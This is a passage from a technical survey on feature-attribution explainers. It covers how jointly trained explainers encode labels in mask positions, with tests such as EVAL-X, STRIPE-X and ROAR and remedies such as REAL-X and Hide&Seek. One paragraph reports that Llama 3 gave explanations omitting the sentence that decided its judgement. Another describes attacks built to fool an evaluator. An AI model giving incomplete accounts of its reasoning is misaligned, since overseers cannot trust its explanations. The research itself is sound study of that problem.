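With D features, D different masks show exactly one feature, and the proof relies on this being enough to give each class its own mask. The explainer works out the class from the full input and shows the feature assigned to it, and the approximator maps that feature back to the class. Since the predictions are already perfect, showing a second feature would only add to the penalty. Using the blank mask for one of the classes lowers the penalty further.

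The same counting argument applies when the black-box model outputs probabilities. An image of 784 pixels has 307,721 masks that show at most two pixels, and each mask could encode a different set of class probabilities.

The lemma describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach. It also doesn't imply that every one-feature explanation is a code. If a single word determined the classifier's output, showing that word would score just as well.

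### Switch features disappear

A second lemma concerns switch features, which determine what other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart may best indicate the patient's risk. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. Troponin matters for every patient, but an explainer trained jointly with its approximator has a reason to leave it out.

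Suppose one explainer shows troponin and the relevant image, and another shows only the image. The second explainer's approximator can still infer whether troponin was abnormal, because the heart image is shown only when it was. The predictions are therefore equally good, but the explainer that omits troponin has the smaller penalty. Jethani and colleagues prove this for any model that works like a decision tree, as long as each branch ends in a different set of features.

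Unlike the film explainer that shows "The", this explainer shows something relevant. But a doctor who read many of its explanations could not tell why the heart image matters for some patients and the X-ray for others.

Jethani and colleagues tested this with L2X and INVASE on artificial data with eleven features, where the sign of the eleventh decides which group of the others determines the label. INVASE, a method by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, decides separately whether to keep each feature and is penalized for each one it keeps. Covert and colleagues describe its three networks: an explainer, an approximator, and a baseline model that predicts the true label from the full input. The baseline makes the noisy REINFORCE-style gradients steadier without changing which explainer is best.

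On the three versions of the data, L2X selected the switch feature for 24%, 31% and 62% of inputs, and INVASE for 41%, 47% and 38%. By the lemma, a penalised method at its optimum would never select it. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's nonzero rates to incomplete training, and L2X's to a limit k that let it select the switch feature without dropping a useful one. The settings fit the explanation for L2X. In the version where it reached 62%, each branch uses four features and k was 5, so one place was always free.

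### Testing for a code with EVAL-X

A fair test needs a model that could not have learned the code. Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, a separate network that predicts the label from a partly hidden input. During its training, a coin toss decides whether each feature is visible, so the mask carries no information about the class. With enough data and a flexible enough network, EVAL-X learns the true probability of each label given the visible values. When it is later given an explainer's mask, it can use the values the mask reveals, but it has not been trained to treat their positions as a signal.

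Training a new model on the explainer's own masks would not provide the same check, because the new model could learn the code too. Running the original classifier on the masked input avoids that problem, but the classifier has to handle out-of-distribution inputs.

Jethani and colleagues ran the test on handwritten digits, with single pixels as features and the true digit as the label. For each method, they chose the setting that showed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of a model given the whole image. They built BASE-X, a jointly trained method, as a control for REAL-X, their own remedy.

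| Method | Accuracy with its own approximator | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

A model given the whole image reached 97.8% accuracy, so L2X lost less than two points by showing only one pixel. A black-or-white pixel at a fixed position allows at most two different guesses, which would be right for about 22% of the digits. The rest of L2X's accuracy must come from the choice of pixel.

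The EVAL-X scores are harder to interpret. In training, a coin toss decides whether each of the 784 pixels is visible, so about 392 are, and a mask with a single visible pixel would practically never occur. A model that answered "1" for every test image would also score L2X's 11.4%, so EVAL-X may have been giving the same answer regardless of the input. The 96.0% is therefore better evidence of encoding than the 11.4%.

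The evidence that INVASE encodes the answer in its selection is weaker still. Jethani and colleagues observe that it seemed to train poorly and selected much the same pixels for every digit. A selection that never changes can't encode the digit, so if INVASE's selection hardly changed, much of its drop from 93.1% to 50.3% could come from EVAL-X's difficulty with sparse masks. BASE-X shows clearer signs of a code, since it marked some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting a few pixels or none.

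Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on the artificial data, where eleven features allow only 2,048 subsets, by training a separate model for each subset. EVAL-X scored at most 0.027 lower than these models on AUROC, a measure of ranking quality where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is reassuring for eleven features, but it doesn't show how well one network handles the subsets of 784 features.

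Encoding also appeared with larger features. On chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart, L2X selected ten blocks of pixels. Its accuracy was 75.0% with its own approximator and 54.0% with EVAL-X. Guessing would give about 50%.

### Does a bottleneck prevent encoding?

VIBI's compression term penalises information in the choice of positions. Jethani and colleagues did not test VIBI, and Bang and colleagues did not test for encoding. Whether the penalty prevents encoding can still be checked by a derivation from VIBI's loss, done here for one visible patch and a uniform reference distribution.

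Suppose the ten digits are equally likely. Without information about the image, the approximator has a prediction loss of ln 10 = 2.30 nats. If the explainer always shows the same patch out of 49 for a given digit, and a different patch for each digit, the patch's position identifies the digit and the prediction loss can fall to zero. The explainer's mask distribution then has a divergence of ln 49 = 3.89 nats from the reference. At β = 0.1, the penalty for this is 0.39, so the code lowers the total loss from 2.30 to 0.39.

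The explainer can do even better by assigning about five patches to each digit and choosing among them at random.

| Explainer | Prediction loss | Divergence | Total at β = 0.1 | Total at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch, no information | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| One patch for each digit | 0 | 3.89 | 0.39 | 3.89 |
| About five patches for each digit | 0 | 2.30 | 0.23 | 2.30 |

The last row reflects a general rule that passing on I nats about the class through positions requires an average divergence of at least I. Encoding the class this way lowers the prediction loss by I and adds a penalty that can be as small as βI, so it can lower the total loss whenever β is below 1. VIBI's main comparison used β = 0.1. It showed four patches rather than one, but counting the divergence for all four draws would raise the penalty for using one patch per digit only to 1.56, which is still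 less than the 2.30 reduction in prediction loss.

Raising β to 1 would remove the reward for encoding, but it would also penalize the explainer for pointing to the evidence. An explainer that always shows the single most informative patch receives the same penalty as one that always shows a code patch.

On long inputs, the penalty can even be lower for the code than for picking an informative word. With the 750 word positions of Bang and colleagues' film classifier and β = 0.1, the penalty for picking "wonderful" with near certainty nearly cancels the gain from a perfect prediction. The explainer could instead pick any position in the first half of the review for "positive" and any position in the second half for "negative". This code's divergence is ln 2 = 0.69 nats, so its penalty is 0.07, about a tenth of the penalty for picking "wonderful".

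These figures assume that the approximator can tell which chunk is visible, which isn't always true. VIBI hides patches by setting them to zero. If the black background of a digit is also zero, a visible background patch looks the same as a hidden one, so a code would have to use patches that contain some ink. The derivation also shows only which solutions the loss rewards, and gradient descent may not find them.

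We can't tell from VIBI's published scores whether it encodes. Approximator fidelity and rationale fidelity both use the approximator that trained with the explainer, and switching from soft masks to hard ones still reveals which positions were selected. Two results on the digits suggest that VIBI doesn't rely on a crude code. With four patches, rationale fidelity was still 68.1% at β = 100, where training shouldn't reward encoding, so much of it presumably came from what the patches showed. Graduate students who rated the patches also found that they captured the digits fairly well.

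The film reviews are more worrying, because Vo and colleagues found that VIBI's ten words were nearly useless to the black-box model. The approximator was an LSTM, which reads words in order and could in principle learn a code based on position. The low score could be due to encoding, or to the penalty pushing the explainer towards random choices. Comparing the accuracy of the LSTM and EVAL-X on the same ten words would help to distinguish these explanations.

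### A definition of encoding

"The approximator uses the positions" is a loose description, and it misses cases where the selected features look sensible. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, make it precise. They treat an explanation as a pair, the set v of selected features and their values a. Let E_v equal 1 when the explainer selects exactly the set v. The explainer encodes if y still depends on E_v once the values are known, so that

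$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\; E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = a),$$

for explanations that come up with more than zero probability. The left side is what someone could infer from the whole explanation, and the right side is what the visible values support by themselves.

One example is an explainer for a model that distinguishes bacterial pneumonia from a cold. It shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it isn't. The choice of feature therefore reveals the diagnosis, even though knowing that a patient is 170 cm tall doesn't help with making it.

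Puli and colleagues prove that an explainer can encode only if the visible values leave it uncertain whether the explainer would have selected those features, and the fact that it did adds information about y. An explainer that always shows the same features can't encode because its selection is never in doubt, and one that picks features by a coin toss can't because the toss is unrelated to y.

The definition also covers explanations that leave out the switch feature. Showing the heart image reveals that troponin was abnormal, which changes what the image implies about the patient's risk. The definition covers a subtler case too, in which the explainer first predicts the answer and then selects a feature that suggests it. For the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," an explainer could use "not great" to predict that the review is negative and then show "terrible", which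 describes the reviewer's day but signals a negative review more strongly on its own.

When an explainer doesn't encode, the two sides of the formula are equal, and a user can predict y from the visible values without accounting for the explainer's choice to show them. But this equality concerns only the prediction of y, not how the black-box model works inside. In the earlier example of the polar bear in the snow, always showing the bear's pixels would not be encoding, even if the classifier used only the snow.

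### Which tests detect encoding?

Puli and colleagues compare tests on a small example with three fair coin tosses, a, b and c. With probability 0.9, the label y equals a if c = 1 and b if c = 0, so c is a switch feature. The table gives the average log-probability of the correct label, and values closer to zero are better. The middle column is for an approximator that has learned the explainer's selection patterns, and the last is for a perfect EVAL-X.

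| What the explainer shows | Own approximator | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a or b it points to | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the one that c points to | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| Always a | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Only the explainer in the second row encodes. Its own approximator does as well with one feature as it would with all three, because it can infer c from which toss is visible. EVAL-X doesn't infer c this way, so the score falls to −0.44.

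Puli and colleagues prove that, with a perfect evaluator, an explainer that encodes cannot reach the best possible EVAL-X score. That score requires the visible values to predict y as well as the full input does, so the choice of features can't add any information about y. They call this weak detection. But the encoding explainer scores higher than the explainers in the last two rows, which show one feature and don't encode, so a user who limits explanations to one feature and picks the highest EVAL-X score would choose the encoding explainer. A strong detector would rank every explainer that encodes below every explainer that doesn't.

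Two other tests, ROAR and FRESH, don't detect encoding even weakly. As Puli and colleagues describe them, both train a new model on the features that the explainer did not select, and give the best score when that model does no better than guessing. If c = 1 and the explainer shows a, the remaining features are b and c, which carry no information about y, so the encoding explainer gets a perfect score.

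The choice of score also matters. If we score EVAL-X by accuracy instead of log-probability, the first two rows of the table tie, because guessing that y equals the visible toss is right 90% of the time in both. Puli and colleagues found such ties in their simulations for both accuracy and AUROC. This affects the 2021 tests, which used both measures. Using accuracy, we can detect a code made of meaningless pixels but may miss an omitted switch.

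Hsia and colleagues tried to pass on the answer without EVAL-X detecting it. They ran a film-review classifier to get its predicted class, then selected the words in the review that were most typical of that class in the training data. They didn't use the classifier in any other way. EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7% with ten words and 91.7% with 50, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. They count a drop of more than 10% as detection, so neither version was detected.

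They conclude that EVAL-X fails at the job it was designed for, which seems partly right. The selected words do carry real evidence about the label, which EVAL-X measures, so a high score isn't an error in that sense. But the classifier may have relied on quite different words, and EVAL-X can't show whether it did. The threshold also matters, since accuracy with a single word was 61.5% and the method would have failed.

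The other attack exploits mistakes in the evaluator. With access to EVAL-X, it could search each review for a single word that made EVAL-X output the desired class, and so match the classifier's accuracy exactly. No evaluator is perfect, so an explainer optimised against a particular one may learn its errors instead of finding evidence.

### STRIPE-X: measuring the code directly

Puli and colleagues propose a score called STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for encoding:

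$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha \, \mathbb{E}\left[I(E_v; y \mid x_v = a)\right].$$

The mutual information in the second term is zero exactly when the explainer doesn't encode. It is estimated by training another network to predict which features the explainer selected, once from the visible values alone and once from the values plus the label. If knowing the label improves the prediction, the selection carries information about the label.

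In the example with three coin tosses, the encoding explainer passes on about 0.10 nats. Puli and colleagues use α = 20, which would lower the explainer's score from −0.44 to about −2.48. An explainer that doesn't encode can't score below −0.69 here, the score for guessing between two equally likely labels. So an explainer whose STRIPE-X score is below the score for guessing must be encoding.

They also tested the score on images made of four patches. The two patches on the left show a colour, and the two on the right show a cat or a dog. The colour determines whether the label comes from the upper or the lower animal.

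| What the explainer shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that counts | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Upper or lower colour patch, depending on the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best suggests the answer | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the animal that counts | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

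Higher is better in every column. ROAR gives two of the encoding explainers the same score as the best one. EVAL-X ranks the same two above the explainer that always shows the lower animal. Only STRIPE-X puts all three encoding explainers at the bottom. When limited to one patch, REAL-X chose the same patch as the explainer in the last row on every image, so it encoded too.

One weakness of STRIPE-X is the choice of α. The proof that it works relies on an α large enough for the given pair of explainers, and an explainer that encodes only slightly needs a larger one. With α fixed at 20, such an explainer could still score well. Raising α also magnifies any error in the estimated mutual information, which could give a bad score to an explainer that doesn't encode.

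Encoding doesn't require joint training either. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge film reviews and list the words behind each judgement. One review was "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." The last sentence was a switch feature, because in other reviews it told the reader to reverse the adjectives. For more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the film but left out the last sentence. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 for guessing.

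Puli and colleagues point out that the prompt had an instruction to include all the words the model had looked at. But it also had an instruction to include as few words as possible, which may have encouraged the omission. The joint objective for explainers contains a similar conflict, since it rewards short selections and doesn't require them to be complete.

### When the explanation method already has the label

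An explanation can also give away the answer because the user supplied that answer as an input. Many attribution methods, including LIME, Grad-CAM and FastSHAP, explain one class at a time, so the user has to name a class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls these methods class-dependent and shows that they can leak the label.

Suppose a film classifier gives a mixed review a 60% chance of being positive, and its probabilities are accurate. If we ask for an explanation of "positive", the method shows "wonderful", which alone suggests a 90% chance of positive. If we ask about "negative", it shows "slow", which alone suggests an 80% chance of negative. If we always ask about the true label, that label's average log-probability is −0.67 given the full review, but −0.15 given only the word shown. A word can't contain more information than the review it comes from, so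 the extra information came from us when we named the true label.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath prove that class-dependent methods can leak the answer, and that leakage can't happen on average when the explanation depends only on the input. L2X and VIBI explain without taking a label as input, so they can't leak the answer in this sense, though they can still encode it. The per-image noise search by Schulz and colleagues uses the true label, and the jump in ResNet-50's accuracy under its noise is the kind of improvement that leakage produces.

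Naming the model's predicted class instead of the true label removes the leak on average, but the explanation can still make the prediction look too certain. *Don't be fooled* gives the example of a hospital note in which a patient "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital, but without "denies" the chance appears to be 80%. A method that selects text to support "will return" may well omit that word, and a doctor who reads only the highlighted text would not see that the patient denied having chest pain.

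The proposed remedy is to score a set of features by how closely it reproduces all the class probabilities:

$$v(S) = -D_{KL}\left(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x_S)\right).$$

In the hospital example, leaving out "denies" changes the probabilities from 55% and 45% to 80% and 20%, a divergence of 0.16 nats. So the word gets credit for keeping the prediction accurate, even though including it lowers the probability of the predicted class. SHAP-KL computes Shapley values from this score separately for each input, while FastSHAP-KL trains a network to produce them in a single forward pass.

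Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP and FastSHAP-KL on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital notes. They added features in order of importance and averaged the log-probability that a model trained on random masks gave to the true label. When FastSHAP's target was the predicted class, FastSHAP-KL scored higher than FastSHAP on the heart recordings (−0.075 against −0.088) and the retinal photographs (−1.400 against −1.851). It scored slightly lower on the notes (−0.634 against −0.627), where LIME and a version of SHAP scored best, at −0.614.

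The remedy also can't show which features support a particular class, because it produces one ranking for the whole set of probabilities. Someone looking for the parts of a molecule that make it kill bacteria would still need a class-dependent method. Such a method is safer here because the user names the same class for every molecule, so the class can't reveal the label.

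## What stops an explainer from encoding the answer?

Encoding the answer in a mask helps an explainer only if the model that scores the mask responds to the code. An approximator trained on the explainer's own masks learns the code. REAL-X therefore trains the approximator on random masks. Hide&Seek replaces hidden features with values from other examples, which makes the mask hard for the approximator to detect. Other methods run the frozen black-box model on the masked input instead of an approximator. These remedies remove the easiest codes, but none rules out encoding completely.

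### Training the approximator on random masks

Jethani and colleagues, who traced encoding to joint training, designed REAL-X to avoid it. The approximator q learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y \mid m(x,r))\right], \qquad r_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5),$$

while the explainer learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda \|s\|_0\right], \qquad s_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(f_j(x)).$$

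Here r is a mask made by fair coin tosses, s is the explainer's mask, m(x, ·) is the input with the hidden features masked, f_j(x) is the explainer's selection probability for feature j, and ‖s‖₀ is the number of visible features. The explainer's objective is the same as in joint training, but the approximator never trains on s. If the explainer shows a particular pixel for every 3, the approximator cannot learn this convention, because in its own training that pixel is visible for half of the 3s and half of all the other digits.

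The two networks can train at the same time, or the approximator can train first. The choice made almost no difference on synthetic data, where AUROC under EVAL-X, the independent evaluator, changed by at most 0.004.

EVAL-X also trains on coin-toss masks, so REAL-X is in effect an explainer trained to do well on EVAL-X. BASE-X, the control, uses the same gradient estimator and penalty as REAL-X but trains its explainer and predictor jointly.

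| Data and method | Accuracy with its own approximator | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| Digits, BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| Chest X-rays, REAL-X | 75.0% | 70.3% |
| Chest X-rays, BASE-X | 74.3% | 51.7% |

The 30-point gap between REAL-X and BASE-X on the digits must come mostly from the change in how the approximator is trained. Some of it may arise because the evaluation favors REAL-X, since an explainer trained against a coin-toss approximator will avoid masks that such models handle badly, whether or not those masks encode anything.

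REAL-X still loses seven points on the digits when EVAL-X replaces its own approximator. The approximator and EVAL-X have the same training objective, so perfect versions of them would agree. The explainer probably found masks that exploit errors in its approximator, much as Hsia and colleagues did on purpose with EVAL-X.

In a test that doesn't depend on any approximator, two radiologists ranked the explanations for 50 chest X-rays by whether the visible parts were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. This is strong evidence that REAL-X's selections make medical sense, but the radiologists weren't judging which parts a model had used, and a selection that shows more of the heart is likely to rank higher.

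The artificial data, where the sign of an eleventh feature decides which of the others matter, have a known answer. These are the results for the three versions of the data:

| | REAL-X | INVASE | BASE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs where the method selected the switch feature | 100%, 100%, 100% | 41%, 47%, 38% | 35%, 25%, 27% |
| Share of important features selected | 98%, 97%, 94% | 81%, 80%, 86% | 85%, 76%, 84% |
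| Share of selected features that don't matter | 10.7%, 6.3%, 2.6% | 1.3%, 3.1%, 1.1% | 1.3%, 1.6%, 1.1% |

REAL-X selected the switch every time but made more false discoveries than INVASE. Jethani and colleagues attribute the false discoveries to the requirement that the approximator predict well from random selections.

### Too many subsets to learn

That demand grows quickly with the number of features. Eleven features have 2,048 subsets, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Masks drawn by coin toss also rarely show as few features as a good explanation does, which is the difficulty EVAL-X had with single pixels. With 100 features, a mask that shows five or fewer of them comes up about once in 10²² draws, so the approximator has to extrapolate for the masks that matter most.

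*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) found signs of this problem in tests of REAL-X. As the sparsity penalty rose, REAL-X's predictions quickly became less accurate, and it predicted best when it selected the most features. The paper also tested REAL-X on artificial data. On the simplest rule, where the label depends on the product of two features, REAL-X found both every time when the data had its original eleven features, with 9% false discoveries. After 89 irrelevant features were added, its F1 score for finding those two was 48 out of 100. (F1 is high only if a method finds most of the important features and selects few others.)

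Drawing masks differently should help. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026), which uses predictions from arbitrary subsets for another purpose, draws a masking rate between 0 and 1 for each example and hides each feature with that probability. It also hides everything in 5% of cases and shows everything in 15%. With 100 features, about one mask in ten then shows five or fewer features, including masks that show none. Training on this broader range of masks took up to twice as many epochs as training on full inputs.

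Even with better masks, REAL-X's objective can favour encoding. REAL-X maximises the EVAL-X score minus a size penalty, so, like EVAL-X, it can reward codes in short explanations. In Puli and colleagues' example with three coin tosses, c decides whether the label follows a or b. With a perfect approximator, showing c along with the right toss scores −0.33 − 2λ, and showing the toss alone scores −0.44 − λ. Showing c therefore scores higher only if λ is below about 0.12. Between 0.12 and 0.25, the best explainer leaves out c and encodes. Under joint training, the explainer drops c for any λ above zero.

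Separate training gives the switch feature some value of its own, but the penalty λ determines whether the explainer still selects it. REAL-X's perfect switch rates came with λ at 0.05 and 0.1. A user who raises λ to get very short explanations could push REAL-X back into encoding the answer.

### Filling hidden features with random draws

Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training but change the filler. With a fixed filler such as zero, the approximator can detect which features are hidden. In their example, a café's profit depends on hot drink sales on cool days and iced drink sales on warm days, so temperature is a switch feature. A jointly trained explainer can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the approximator learns that a hidden temperature means a warm day.

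Hide&Seek replaces the blank with a plausible temperature. Its explainer gives each feature a mask value m_j between 0 and 1, and the approximator receives

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\,\hat{x}_j,$$

where x̂_j is the same feature's value in a randomly chosen training example. On a 30-degree day with a draw of 10 degrees, a mask value of 0.9 gives 28 degrees and a mask value of 0.1 gives 12. The approximator sees an ordinary temperature in both cases. Because the mask is continuous, gradients pass through it directly, without the noisy estimators that INVASE and REAL-X need. After training, features with a mask value above 0.5 count as important.

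The loss is the prediction error plus λ_t times the average mask value, with

$$\lambda_t = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^2 \lambda_{\max}$$

at epoch t of T. Halfway through training, the sparsity weight is only a quarter of its final value. The approximator can therefore learn from nearly complete inputs before the explainer starts to hide things. This schedule matters a great deal. When the weight grew in a straight line instead, Hide&Seek found 78% of the important features on average, compared with 98% for the quadratic schedule.

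Ellinson and colleagues compared the methods on the same kind of artificial data that Jethani and colleagues used. The ranges cover the three versions with a switch feature, each a median of 20 runs:

| Method | Switch found | Important features found | False discoveries | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 97–99% | 3–4% | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 100% | 88–98% | 4–15% | 76 seconds |
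| INVASE | about 51% | 83–90% | 1–9% | 79 minutes |
| L2X | about 58% | 44–53% | 47–65% | 3 seconds |

When INVASE misses an important feature, it is almost always the switch feature. The share of important features selected rose to at least 99.8% when Ellinson and colleagues added the switch feature to INVASE's selections by hand.

They also prove a result that may explain why INVASE and L2X fail to select the switch about half the time. If all that matters about a feature is which of several ranges it falls in, a jointly trained pair can omit it whenever it falls in the most common range, without losing accuracy. Here the two ranges are equally likely, so this code omits the switch for 50% of inputs. Jethani and colleagues' lemma describes a better code that never selects the switch, and INVASE may sometimes learn that code. In one set of runs with slightly correlated features, it selected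 the switch only 6% of the time.

The run times reflect the implementations more than the remedies. Hide&Seek has about 3,000 parameters, REAL-X 57,000 and INVASE 100,000. Hide&Seek also updates its networks once per epoch, while REAL-X splits the 10,000 training examples into batches of 1,000 and updates ten times. Both ran for 500 epochs, so the number of updates could account for most of the 15-fold difference in run time. The gains in accuracy are also hard to attribute to the filler, because Hide&Seek differs from the other methods in its training schedule and soft masks too. Running Hide&Seek with zeros in place of the random draws would isolate the filler's effect.

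### Can random draws leak?

Drawing each feature separately ignores the connections between them. If iced tea is selling well and the replacement temperature is 5 degrees, an approximator that has learned the usual pattern could detect that the temperature is a replacement. It would be better to draw the temperature from its conditional distribution given the visible sales figures. Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage would then be impossible. The filled-in input would have the same distribution as a real one, so the approximator could not tell replaced values from originals.

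Their argument holds for a fixed set of visible features, but an explainer chooses the set after reading the input. Suppose the only feature, x, is a fair coin toss and the label equals x. The explainer shows x when it is 0 and hides it when it is 1, and a fresh toss replaces the hidden value. If the approximator's input is 1, that value must be a replacement, so x was hidden and the label is certainly 1.

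On average, this explainer passes on 0.31 bits about the label. Hiding x at random half the time would pass on 0.19 bits, so the extra 0.12 bits come from choosing when to hide x. If the filler were a value that never occurs in real data, the same explainer would pass on the full bit.

Random draws thus shrink this code without eliminating it. They also seem to remove the incentive to use it. If each visible feature adds λ to the loss, always showing x gives a lower loss than the code for any λ below about 0.95, and never showing x gives a lower loss for any λ above about 0.43. These ranges overlap, so at every λ the code has a higher loss than at least one explainer that doesn't encode the answer. This may be why Ellinson and colleagues saw so little leakage, though one coin-toss example can't show that the same holds for larger problems.

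Soft masks also leave room for the explainer to encode the answer. Mixing two independent values with a mask value of 0.5 halves the variance, so half-hidden features vary less than real ones, and an approximator could learn to detect the difference. A mask value of 0.4 also passes some of the feature to the approximator, even though the user sees that feature marked as unimportant.

In practice, Hide&Seek's switch accuracy stayed at or above 99.4% even when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9. Ellinson and colleagues also tried knockoffs, a statistical method for generating replacements that respect the correlations. Knockoffs did no better than separate draws, and on one version of the data they reduced the share of important features found from 98% to 89%. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee behind knockoffs fails when the selection depends on the input.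 Their argument for conditional draws has the same weakness.

Correlated real features were harder. Ellinson and colleagues took credit-card customers' actual records, generated labels from known rules, and measured the F1 score:

| Rule for the label | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, no switch | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| Rule 2, no switch | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| Rule 3, no switch | 100 | 99 | 69 |
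| Age switches between rules 1 and 2 | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| Age switches between rules 1 and 3 | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| Age switches between rules 2 and 3 | 71 | 62 | 52 |

Hide&Seek did best on all three rules with a switch, but between 28% and 39% of the features it selected there were wrong. INVASE was clearly best on rule 2, which depends on four consecutive monthly bills. This may be because drawing features separately creates customers whose bill is huge one month and tiny the next, so the approximator trains on records that never occur. Rule 2 also has no switch to hide, so INVASE gains less from encoding the answer.

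### Running the frozen black-box model on the masked input

REAL-X and Hide&Seek still score explanations with an approximator, which may predict the label from evidence that the black-box model ignores, as with the polar bear and the snow. Scoring with the black-box model itself avoids this problem. Its weights are also frozen, so it can't learn to decode an answer that the explainer encodes. LAX and FEX both train their explainers this way.

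The drawback is that a partly blanked image is an out-of-distribution input. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on the modified photographs reached 63.5%. Missing information therefore explains at most 13 points of the 76-point fall, and the rest occurs because the first network wasn't trained on images with this filler.

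A wrong explanation can score well if the model isn't retrained after features are removed. Hooker and colleagues built a dataset with 16 features, of which only four were informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, with those four at the bottom. Without retraining, accuracy fell soon after they began removing the uninformative features, so the ranking looked good. This is probably because all 16 features share a source of noise, which the model uses the uninformative features to subtract, and replacing them with a constant disrupts the subtraction. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they began removing the four informative features.

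Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), applies this idea to images. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trains five new models from scratch on each modified dataset. If the explanation is good, the new models' accuracy should fall sharply. Several popular gradient methods did no better than a random ranking.

But the new model also learns from the shape of the mask. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, split the information that a filled-in image x′ carries about the class C into three terms, where M is the mask:

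$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The first term is the information the pixels add about the class once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask alone gives about the class. The last term cancels the second only if the mask is hard to infer from the image. With a constant filler, the last term is close to zero because a small network can identify the replaced pixels almost perfectly.

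Masks can reveal a lot about the label even when the explanation method wasn't trained to encode it. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on just the masks from ordinary gradient-based explanations of CIFAR-10 photographs, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full images.

In ROAR, this leak makes a good explanation look bad. If the mask covers exactly the object, the retrained model can recognise the object from the shape of the hole, and its accuracy stays high. If a test instead retrains on only the selected features, the same leak makes an encoding explainer look good.

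### A filler that hides the mask

To make the filler less conspicuous, Rong and colleagues set each hidden pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the diagonal ones, and add a little noise. When neighbouring pixels are also hidden, the averages form a system of linear equations, which is solved for all the hidden pixels at once.

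They then ranked eight explanation methods on CIFAR-10, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a constant filler and retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. With the new filler, it was 0.61. Retraining also had little effect on the rankings when the new filler was used. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for one removal order and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. Testing one method without retraining took 33 seconds, compared with about 65 minutes for ROAR.

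These results suggest that testing on the frozen model is reasonable if the filler is good enough, at least for ranking methods on small photographs. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that this test, called ROAD, persistently favours blurry maps, as does ROAR. Consistent with this, when Zhang and colleagues earlier ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, their noise-based method InputIBA scored slightly worse than Grad-CAM, and smoothing its maps closed the gap.

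### Can mask shape steer a frozen model?

A frozen classifier can't learn that one pixel in the corner means "7", but it may already respond to the shapes of some masks. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) describes tests that hide the object in a photograph with a mask of exactly its shape. For classes with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy fell much less when the mask was filled with black or grey than with layer masking, in which the network doesn't process the hidden region at all. The classifier apparently recognised these objects from the outline of the filled region.

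An explainer trained against such a classifier could exploit this by cutting a suggestive outline into an irrelevant part of the picture. A coarse mask makes that harder, since an 8 × 8 grid like the one LAX used for digits can't show much detail. Layer masking or a less conspicuous filler should also make it harder. Small, scattered changes in a fine mask could also act like adversarial noise, as in the per-image masks that Dabkowski and Gal found to overfit.

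Freezing the classifier is also not enough to make the explainer keep switch features. If the filler falls on the same side of the threshold as the switch's real value, hiding the switch doesn't change the classifier's output, so a size penalty will favour hiding it. For example, if the filler is zero and the switch turns on above zero, the explainer could leave out the switch for every input where it is off.

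### Adding a bottleneck penalty

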